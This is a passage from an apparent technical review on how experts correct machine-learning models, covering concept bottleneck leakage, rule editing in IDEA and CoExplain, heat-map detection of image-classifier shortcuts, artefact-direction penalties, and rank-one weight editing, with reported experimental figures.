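Koh and colleagues then replaced the model's findings with the recorded ones, starting with the finding whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two findings reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels stored in the dataset, most of them by a single radiologist, and no doctor took part in the test. The researchers say studies with people would be needed to show that a doctor and the model together beat either alone. There is still room for such help, since *KneeFS-Net* (2026), a compact network, gave the exact grade for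 only 70.3% of 826 held-out knees from the same study.

A bottleneck can also weaken a spurious association. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then switched the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds in training, and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. The researchers don't expect every set of concepts to give this benefit.

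### Correcting one patient or correcting the rule

Replacing a finding changes the prediction for one patient but doesn't change the model, so the model will report the same false bone spur for the next patient whose image has the same flaw. Changing f, the rule that links findings to severity, affects every patient.

Suppose the rule is severity = 0.2 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs. Two patients both score 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, but the first patient's spurs are an artefact.

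| | Patient with false spurs | Patient with real spurs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spur score set to 0 for the first patient | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Weight of spurs lowered from 0.5 to 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Correcting the finding changes the prediction for only one patient, so it has perfect specificity and no generality. Lowering the weight edits the model itself, like changing the asthma term in the pneumonia model. It requires evidence about patients in general, and someone has to check how it affects them.

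A doctor who keeps deleting the same false bone spur has found a fault in g, but deleting the spur doesn't fix g. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from such corrections. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point to a 2023 method by Steinmann and others that learns to reapply earlier corrections.

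A model can get the intermediate findings right and still learn the wrong rule for combining them. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) describes models trained to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs were even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. If even counts as 0 and odd as 1, subtraction gives the right answer for all of them (0 − 0 = 0, 1 − 1 = 0, 1 − 0 = 1), and the models learned to subtract. They then failed on even–odd pairs, where subtraction gives −1 instead of 1, and correcting the digits cannot fix this.

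A person can correct a rule by hand only if they can read it. In the knee model, f was a three-layer network with no single weight for bone spurs. Koh and colleagues also tried a version in which f was a weighted sum, like the invented rule above. It was about as accurate before any corrections, but correcting findings improved it less, and they could not explain why.

### Scores that carry hidden information

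A correction works as intended only if a score measures the concept it is named after. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this condition can fail. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. They left every 4 and 5 out of the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a model given only those values could do no better than guess, at 50% accuracy. Their model reached 69%, so its concept scores must have carried other information about the digits.

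The extra accuracy came from *leakage*, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts. The probability the first stage assigns to the digit being a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. One shape might score 3% and another 0.1%, and the second stage learned to use such differences. This happened even though the researchers had finished training the first stage before they introduced the odd-or-even task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts, and here that gain is 19 points.

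An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the model had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also encoded information about the third number.

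Leakage can cause a correct edit to make a prediction worse. Suppose a knee model has no score for bone cysts, and raises its spur score from 1.0 to 1.4 whenever it detects one, because cysts go with severe arthritis. A radiologist who correctly resets the score to 1.0 also deletes the model's only trace of the cyst, so the predicted severity drops and becomes less accurate. Koh and colleagues saw something like this in a jointly trained model with a very small λ, whose error rose slightly after they replaced its predicted findings with the true ones.

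Verghese and colleagues measured the problem on the bird photographs. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

where R(S) is the average loss after correcting S and R(∅) is the loss with no corrections, so a positive η means that true information made the model worse. Their models had 50 named attributes and an extra channel that could carry anything else from the image. In models with ordinary training, correcting all 50 attributes increased the loss by 0.0198 on average.

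One known remedy is to train the model to do well when someone has corrected every attribute. After this training, full correction now lowered the loss slightly. But few people will check 50 attributes, and when Verghese and colleagues corrected them one at a time in 512 random orders, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections in 91.2% of the orders. The harm tended to be greater when the attributes explained less of the task.

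### Remedies for leakage

Verghese and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. They let only the second stage and the extra channel adapt to this penalty, so the model can't reduce it by changing its concept scores. The share of correction orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2% to 51.4%, and the average worst harm fell from 0.0054 to only 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy.

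A simpler idea is to round each probability to yes or no before passing it on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls the rounded answers hard labels and the probabilities soft labels. Rounding removes fine differences between probabilities, but it also removes the model's uncertainty and doesn't completely stop extra information from leaking through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image. They also tried giving the model spare room for missing concepts and forcing the scores to be uncorrelated, but information leaked in both cases.

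Other methods restrict what information the scores can carry or what they can influence. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises surplus information during training. The resulting models grew steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, while the accuracy of ordinary joint models dipped partway through. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* limits which concepts may influence one another and the outcome, so that the second stage can't use irrelevant ones.

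*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for keeping the leakage, on the grounds that it does no harm if corrections leave the hidden information in place. Some models store each concept as a long list of numbers, and a correction swaps one list for another that also carries the extra information, so information about the cyst in the example above could survive the correction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects that such models may be even harder to interpret, because richer representations tend to leak more. Verghese and colleagues also proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions proposed for harmless leakage and still get much worse when someone corrects it.

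The choice depends on what the expert needs. A radiologist who only wants a better grade after a correction can accept leakage that remains afterward. But if she wants to judge whether the model gives bone spurs too much weight, she can't accept it, because she doesn't know what else the spur score contains.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A perfect bottleneck would stop the model from using any sign of disease that wasn't on the list. The knee data originally included 18 findings besides the grade. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including the cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays didn't show them. The model had too few examples to learn these findings, and including them made its grades less accurate. A rare finding can still matter greatly to the patient who has it, and the list could not have included signs that radiologists have never named.

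Leakage can help locate such gaps. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts better from soft scores than from hard ones, the list may be missing a finding, and experts can try to refine it.

A machine can also propose the concepts. Some methods extract them from what a trained network has already learned, and others ask a large general-purpose model to suggest them. People then have to check that the names fit, and the model's accuracy is weak evidence that they do. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that under certain conditions even random concepts preserve a model's accuracy if there are enough of them. It proposes arranging decisions in a tree and giving each branch only a few concepts, so that random ones are no longer enough.

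Leakage scores can mislead too, because a model can score low by making little use of its concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a score for how much more a predicted concept reveals about the outcome than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied it to several models trained on machine-discovered concepts. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052. Another design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and largely bypasses its concepts.

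### Editing a language model's decisions with IDEA

Researchers have also built concept layers into language models, as Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues did in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, instead leave the language model unchanged and build a small, readable model of its decisions. For a decision such as whether to approve a loan, the language model first proposes yes-or-no factors, such as stable employment. It then rates how likely approval is for up to 256 combinations of factors, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A fitting procedure works out what number each phrase stands for and, at the same time, how much each factor counts:

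P(approve) = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Each f is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if not, β is its weight, γ is the weight of a pair of factors, and σ converts the total into a probability. This is an additive model with pair terms, like the one for pneumonia. For a new applicant, the language model reads the application and fills in the factors. If the application does not specify some factors, the language model guesses them 50 times and IDEA averages the results.

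The language model listed seven factors for the loan data, six of which were among the nine that three credit analysts independently named. Its list left out the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, regional economic conditions and the quality of the guarantor. Adding these three factors raised accuracy by 2.3%.

An expert can remove a factor by setting its weight and its pair terms to zero. In the researchers' tests, this eliminated the factor's influence, while telling a language model to ignore the factor removed only 6% to 43% of it. But zeroing these terms guarantees removal only from the formula. The language model still reads the whole application when it guesses the open factors, so a bad credit history could lower its guess about employment even after an expert has removed credit history. The tests could not have detected this because they held the other factors constant.

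He and colleagues also tested whether experts' edits fix mistakes. They took 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each of five datasets. Experts removed irrelevant factors or added missing ones, which fixed 38 cases. The researchers gave equivalent feedback in words to a language model prompted to reason step by step, and this fixed 12.

The choice of cases limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Every case had only two possible answers and the initial answer was always wrong, so any edit that changed the answer counted as a success, and no edit could make a correct answer wrong. Even random changes would have fixed some cases. If the experts knew that all the cases were errors, they also knew the right answers. The figure of 12 comes from a different system, tested on cases chosen because IDEA got them wrong, not because that system did.

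He and colleagues don't report how the same edits affect cases that IDEA had right. Changing a weight in the loan model changes the rule for every applicant. IDEA's best average accuracy was 78.6%, or 786 right and 214 wrong in 1,000 cases. Fixing 38% of the errors would gain 81 cases, but the edits would cancel that gain if they also made about 10% of the correct answers wrong. The result suggests that experts can change answers as intended more reliably by editing a weight than by writing a sentence, but it doesn't show that the edited model is more accurate.

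Many of IDEA's mistakes would not require a new rule. In a separate analysis of errors with the largest language model they used, He and colleagues traced 31.6% to misread factors, 42.8% to the formula, and the rest to guesses about open factors. With the smallest model, misreading caused 58.4% of errors. In one case it judged that an executive had evaluated a proposal thoroughly, although the text said he had dismissed it without reviewing the data. A person can correct that factor for that case without changing the weights.

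### Writing the rules together with the model

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can rewrite a model's rules. Their system, CoExplain, shows a neural network's behaviour as a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether a house has more than three bedrooms. When a user edits the flowchart, CoExplain converts it into an equivalent neural network and can train that network further on data. The user can restrict this training to the cut-off values or let it rearrange the questions, with a penalty for differing from the user's version. CoExplain then shows the result as a new flowchart, which the user can accept in whole or in part.

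The 43 participants worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read the network's rules, 14 could edit rules by hand, and 14 could edit them with CoExplain's help. To create a disagreement, the researchers trained the original network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule drawn from another part.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
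|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to match the guideline rule | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

Editing moved the model towards the guideline and away from its original data, and CoExplain's help recovered about half of the accuracy that hand editing lost on the original data. The gain on the guideline's data is less impressive than it looks, because participants began with a rule that came from those data and the overall difference between the three groups on this measure was not statistically significant. The study shows that people can transfer a given rule into a model, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise which of two conflicting rules is right.

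The evidence that editing the rules helps people understand the model is stronger. On the heart disease task, people who could only read the rules predicted the model's answer correctly in 74.4% of cases with the rules in view, compared with 92.8% for those who edited by hand and 93.9% for those who used CoExplain. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the editors were predicting a model built from rules they had written.

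Most of the 14 people who edited by hand preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even when the guideline was more accurate. One said that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Only one of the 14 studied medicine, so on the heart disease task most were overriding the data with a layperson's intuition.

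## Image classifiers that rely on stickers, tags and collars

Most image classifiers have no layer of named findings, so an expert can't directly see what a prediction depends on, but researchers have found many of them using shortcuts. According to *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), a network that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on medical devices or lettering in the image instead of signs of disease. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues mention melanoma detectors that treated a sticking plaster as evidence against cancer, because plasters appeared only beside benign lesions in the training data.

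An ordinary part of the scene can mislead a model in the same way. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) studied networks that predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities. The networks had learned that people with a visible collar are not blond, because the training photographs included many dark-haired men in suits. A tag, plaster or collar that a model relies on like this is often called an *artefact*.

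### How heat maps reveal a shortcut

A *heat map* colours each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a prediction. The simplest kind shows the *input gradient*, which is how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Another kind divides the output itself among the pixels. It works backwards through the network, splitting each layer's share among the numbers that fed into it, until the pixels' scores add up to the model's output:

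Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Here f(x) is the output for image x, such as the score for "horse", and Rₚ is the part assigned to pixel p.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this method on a classifier of everyday photographs. For many horse pictures, the heat map was brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed even though the dataset was a standard benchmark. A neural network trained for the same task relied mostly on the horse and rider, though both models had excellent test scores.

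The researchers then tested what the heat maps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's prediction but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the heat maps automatically by similarity, so an expert needs to look at only a few examples from each group instead of inspecting thousands one at a time. The horse pictures fell into four groups, according to whether the classifier relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on the tag in upright pictures, or on the tag in wide ones.

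Grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network that the team had missed when inspecting heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the team had padded the edges of the others. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane.

### Penalising sensitivity to the wrong region

Once an expert has found a shortcut, they can mark its location and retrain the model to ignore it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

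L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers. For image n and class k, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives k. The term shrinks as the model gives more probability to the correct class.

The middle term is the new penalty. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the expert marked pixel i of image n as irrelevant and 0 if not, so unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty. The derivative ∂/∂xₙᵢ gives the rate at which the summed log-probabilities of all the classes change as pixel xₙᵢ changes. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally. The last term penalizes large weights θⱼ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

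Suppose a model is choosing between two classes and is 90% sure of one. If a marked pixel has a weight of 2 on the log-odds scale, the rate of change is 2 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −1.6, and the pixel adds the square of this, 2.56, to the penalty before multiplication by λ₁. Halving the weight at the same confidence cuts this to 0.64. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the model rely less on the tag, provided the model can still classify correctly from other parts of the image.

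Ross and colleagues chose not to reward sensitivity to the relevant regions, because small changes anywhere may barely affect a high-confidence prediction, and nobody knows in advance how large the effect should be.

Held-out accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ if the held-out images contain the same artefact. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference.

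The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same design on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to about the level for ordinary digits. In a simpler task with coloured squares, marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to make the network switch to a different rule, as long as every batch of training images included some of them.

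### Diseased leaves on a dish of agar

In an early test with a scientist, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus that causes spots (*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, 2020). For the images, they cut discs from the leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with an ordinary colour camera and a *hyperspectral* one, which records many more wavelengths, including some the eye can't see.

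The hyperspectral network reached 99% accuracy, which seemed suspicious for such a difficult task. Heat maps showed that it identified infected samples by the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so the pattern was real in the laboratory, but it would be useless in a field.

A plant physiologist examined the predictions and heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. Masks based on this one decision marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant in every image. The researchers then retrained the network with a version of the penalty that measures sensitivity at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

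They had no images without the agar problem, so they tested the networks on images with the background replaced by uniform values. The scores below give equal weight to healthy and infected leaves, so guessing would score 50%.

| Background in the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Real agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

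The corrected network scored 4 points lower than the uncorrected one on the original images, and 6 or 32 points higher when the agar carried no information. But its score also fell when the background changed. It may still have relied partly on the agar, or the artificial backgrounds may have disrupted its predictions. This test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but no setting the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely. They attribute this to the photographs not recording light outside the visible range, which the corrected hyperspectral network mainly relied on.

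Schramowski and colleagues also tested a correction that changes the training data and works with any kind of model. For each training image, they added copies with the irrelevant part randomized and the label unchanged. On pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner, adding one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Adding three raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as training with the penalty.

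### Removing a direction inside the network

Masks work only if the artefact occupies a specific part of the image. If one hospital's X-rays are brighter than another's, a mask would have to cover the whole image. Dreyer and colleagues therefore correct the activations inside the network, where brightness may have a recognisable effect. Annotators then need to record only whether each image contains the artefact.

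An image's activations at one layer correspond to a point in a space with many dimensions. To find the *artefact direction*, Dreyer and colleagues in effect take the direction from the average point for images without the artefact to the average point for images with it. Many earlier methods trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups and used the direction that separated them best, which can be misleading. Suppose an artefact adds 1 to the first of two activations, and both activations also contain the same random noise. The artefact's true direction is (1, 0), but a classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives the direction (1, −1).

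In tests where the researchers inserted the artefact themselves, they could measure its true direction. The difference between averages had a similarity above 90% to that direction, while directions from classifiers scored below 60%.

One way to use the direction is to *project it out*:

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

Here a is the list of activations for an image, v is the artefact direction scaled to length 1, and z is the average of a over images without the artefact. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results, which measures how far the image lies from the average along v. Subtracting that amount gives every image the average value in this direction. Projection needs no retraining and does not change the weights, whereas a rank-one update changes a weight matrix directly.

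Dreyer and colleagues propose penalising the output's sensitivity along the direction v instead. Their penalty is (∇f · v)², where ∇f lists how fast the output f changes with each activation. They train the later layers with this penalty and freeze the earlier ones so that v keeps its meaning.

They tested the methods on four datasets. In three, they added an artefact to the training images of one class. They brightened hand X-rays used to estimate age, made almost invisible changes to the pixels of skin-lesion images, and added a timestamp to everyday photographs. The fourth dataset already contained its artefact, the collar. The table gives the accuracy of VGG-16, one of their three network designs, on images without and with the artefact.

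| Correction | Brightness | Pixel change | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 / 49.8% | 76.2 / 34.9% | 68.7 / 43.5% | 93.7 / 82.8% |
| Penalty on marked regions | 78.8 / 49.8% | 76.7 / 42.8% | 68.6 / 49.6% | 93.7 / 91.2% |
| Projection | 78.9 / 77.4% | 75.1 / 49.0% | 68.3 / 62.6% | 56.6 / 60.8% |
| Penalty on the direction | 78.8 / 77.7% | 74.3 / 57.0% | 68.5 / 62.6% | 93.6 / 92.6% |

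Marking regions did not help with brightness, as expected. The penalty on the direction gave the best or equal-best accuracy on images with the artefact in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, but it lowered accuracy on images without the artefact by up to 5.5 points. It also did not always remove the artefact's effect completely, and the VGG-16 network still did 17 points worse on skin images with the pixel change than on those without it.

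The penalty can also apply to a single class. In the timestamp test, the artefact appeared only on pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Projection made the network worse at recognising digital clocks and scoreboards, which contain numbers. Penalising only the score for "tench" avoided this.

### Valid features that share the direction

Projecting out the collar direction lowered accuracy on people without collars from 93.7% to 56.6%. In another network, which classified skin lesions, projection lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.2% to 19.7%. The method assumes that images without the artefact don't differ along the artefact's direction, but a network can use the same direction for other information that matters for classification.

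Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse detector that relies on the striped hurdles in riding pictures. Removing the network's direction for hurdles also weakens its signal for stripes, which it needs to recognise zebras. If the two directions have a similarity of 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, removing the hurdle direction by projection shortens the stripe direction to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its original length.

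They found such an overlap in a real skin-lesion network. Some images contain a bright lamp reflection, and the direction for it also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

Their remedy, *reactive correction*, applies the projection only to images that meet a condition. The condition may be that the network predicts a class linked to the artefact, that a separate detector finds the artefact in the image, or both. An expert could also decide for each image. They tested the method on skin lesion images with three artefacts already in the data: plasters, pen marks and reflections. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then on images to which they had added a reflection.

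| When the correction acts | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3 / 50.1% | 79.5 / 20.1% | 85.3 / 57.9% |
| Always | 61.0 / 45.1% | 63.8 / 56.8% | 51.5 / 51.7% |
| On linked predictions | 83.3 / 59.5% | 78.2 / 47.7% | 78.6 / 65.7% |
| On linked predictions, if the detector also finds the artefact | 83.0 / 50.3% | 79.2 / 27.4% | 84.4 / 63.0% |

Both conditions greatly reduce the damage to clean images. Accuracy on images with a reflection matters just as much, because a correction that never acted would also leave clean images undamaged. With the stricter condition, accuracy on images with a reflection improved by almost nothing for ResNet-18 and by 7 points for VGG-16, compared with 37 points for VGG-16 under constant projection. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the condition sometimes fails to trigger the correction when it should, so reactive correction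 improves specificity but can lose efficacy.

When the correction acts on an image, it can still remove valid information, and it can also fail altogether. In a test with artificial birds, a green box made three networks predict the wrong species. Reactive correction raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, but no version of the method helped the other two networks.

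### Using a vision-language model to mark the regions

Doctors rarely have time to mark artefacts image by image. Koebler and colleagues instead use a *vision-language model*, a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The expert writes only a short description of how to recognise each class.

The method starts with the training images on which the classifier is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident answers. It makes a heat map for each image and groups the important pixels into clusters by position. The vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the image, its correct label, the clusters and the expert's description. It writes an assessment of whether each cluster covers something relevant, and a second request turns this text into a yes or no. The clusters judged irrelevant become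 the mask A in the loss of Ross and colleagues.

In a test on knee X-rays, the researchers added "L" or "R" tags to half of the healthy knees in the training data but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The classifier therefore did worst on arthritic knees with a tag. The correction raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 16 percentage points, averaged over seven training runs, without lowering overall accuracy. It also helped the worst-performing group in a test on skin lesions, where coloured plasters appeared in half of the benign training images and only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones.

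A simpler method, training on equal numbers of images from each group, improved results even more for the worst-performing group of knee images. However, it considerably lowered overall accuracy, and it requires someone to record which images have tags.

The results depend on the vision-language model. Of the clusters that GPT-4o rejected in knee X-rays, 87% contained part of a tag. With the newer GPT-5, this share was 100%, and the gain in the worst group rose to 20 points. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the share was 42%, and the gain fell to 9 points. These percentages don't count tags that a model overlooked.

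Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical images agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases. The study doesn't include a comparable check by doctors, who would be better able to notice a subtle medical mistake.

GPT-4o could recognise a tag, but it couldn't judge which part of a knee matters for arthritis. On skin images it rejected nearly everything outside the lesion, which removed shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned but would also discard a useful sign in the surrounding skin. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't always put what they look for into words, and that relevant and misleading features sometimes occupy the same place, in which case no mask can separate them.

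### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

These methods all begin with a person or a model recognising the shortcut in an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can do this without knowing what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding an artefact to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the artefact to images that each network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as reliant on it if more than 85% of those images switched to the artefact's class. They also trained normal networks for comparison.

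When an image contained a tag, the heat map highlighted it whether or not the network relied on tags. The researchers scored how closely each map matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On dog photographs, maps based on the input gradient scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that didn't. An expert who trusted such a map could correct a fault that the model didn't have.

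An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, and the heat maps for those images can't highlight a tag. The network that relied on the tag and the normal network did produce somewhat different maps for these images, but an engineer usually has only one network and so can't make that comparison. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the heat-map methods found it reliably, even when the researchers knew it was there.

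They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for classifiers that relied on an artefact.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible artefacts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |
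| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious, but no group's median rating fell below the neutral 3 without a warning. Even after a warning, only people shown how important named concepts were to the classifier tended to reject it. That method tests concepts listed in advance, so it can't find an artefact missing from the list.

Some evidence is more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown artefacts, and according to its title, some "may be effective". The aeroplane padding was also a real shortcut that nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by grouping heat maps from the whole dataset, a method that Adebayo and colleagues didn't test. However, the padding was present in the images Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, and grouping is unlikely to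 help with a blur that individual heat maps don't show.

Adding or removing a suspected artefact, as with the tag on the Ferrari, is more reliable than a heat map because it directly measures the artefact's effect on the prediction. However, someone must first have a particular artefact in mind to test.

Ross and colleagues suggest a way to look for networks that rely on different features without an expert marking any pixels first. They train a network, treat the pixels it is most sensitive to as if an expert had marked them irrelevant, and train another that has to rely on something else. After several rounds, an expert can compare networks that reach similar accuracy for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second network avoided using the squares, although nobody had marked them. By the last round, some networks had started to use the squares again, so an expert still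 has to choose among the networks.

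## Rewriting one rule in an image classifier's weights

Sometimes an expert wants a classifier to treat one thing as it already treats another, rather than just ignore an artefact. For example, a classifier that recognises vehicles partly by their wheels may fail on a car with wooden ones. Santurkar and colleagues address this by changing the weights of one layer so that the network responds to any wooden wheel as it would to an ordinary one. If the model were instead trained further on pictures of cars with wooden wheels, it might still fail on scooters and trucks that have them.

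### A layer as a memory

The method comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which edits networks that generate pictures. The paper treats a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A *key*, k, is the list of numbers that enters the layer at one position in the image. The layer multiplies the key by its weight matrix W to produce the *value*, Wk. Later layers turn the value for "dome" into a dome. If someone changes W so that the key for "dome" produces the value for "tree", the network will draw trees where it used to draw domes. The change affects every picture because the layer uses the same weights at every position, and similar objects produce similar keys.

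Bau and colleagues used this to correct a generator that had learned to draw watermarks on churches, like those on stock photographs. In 1,000 generated pictures, they counted 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Changing one direction in one layer removed them all. Switching off the 60 units most closely linked to the watermark text instead left four at the bottom and began to alter the rest of the picture.

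A matrix can store pairs without interference if the keys are *orthogonal*, meaning that multiplying any two of them number by number and adding the results gives zero. In one of Bau and colleagues' examples, each key has 512 numbers, so at most 512 keys can be orthogonal to one another. A layer that has to store more patterns than that needs overlapping keys, so its weights are a compromise that keeps the total error small.

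### Deriving the update

Let K be a table whose columns are all the keys the layer has stored, and V the table of their values. The derivation assumes that training found the weights W that minimise the total squared error, ‖V − WK‖². These weights satisfy WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The product KKᵀ, written C, summarises which combinations of numbers are common among the keys.

An editor now wants a particular key k to produce a new value v. The new matrix W′ should store this pair exactly and otherwise keep the error as small as possible:

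minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k = v

The standard solution to such a problem adds one term to the earlier equation, so that W′C = WC + Λkᵀ. Λ is a list of unknown numbers, one for each output of the layer, that enforces the constraint. Multiplying both sides by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Applying this matrix to k must give v, so Wk + Λ(kᵀC⁻¹k) = v. Solving for Λ and substituting the result gives the full update:

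W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The difference v − Wk is the change the editor wants in the output. The list C⁻¹k determines how strongly each input triggers that change, and dividing by the number kᵀC⁻¹k scales the update so that k produces exactly v. The update is rank-one because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of C⁻¹k. Meng and colleagues use the same formula to edit facts in language models.

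### Where side effects come from

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its weight matrix W is the identity, so it passes every key through unchanged, and C is also the identity. The editor wants k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 1). The desired change is v − Wk = (−1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The added matrix has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

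The edited layer turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. It still turns the unrelated key (0, 1) into (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with k, now produces (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). For any key q, the change in output is

W′q − Wq = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is 0 for the unrelated key and 0.6 for the overlapping one, so the overlapping key receives 60% of a change meant for another key. If wooden wheels and wooden crates have similar keys, an edit to the wheels will also affect the crates.

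The matrix C reduces this damage for common keys, but can increase it for rare ones. In the example, C is the identity if the layer has stored (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. The last column shows the result of the same edit with the new C if the layer has also stored (0.6, 0.8) nine times.

| Key | Before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
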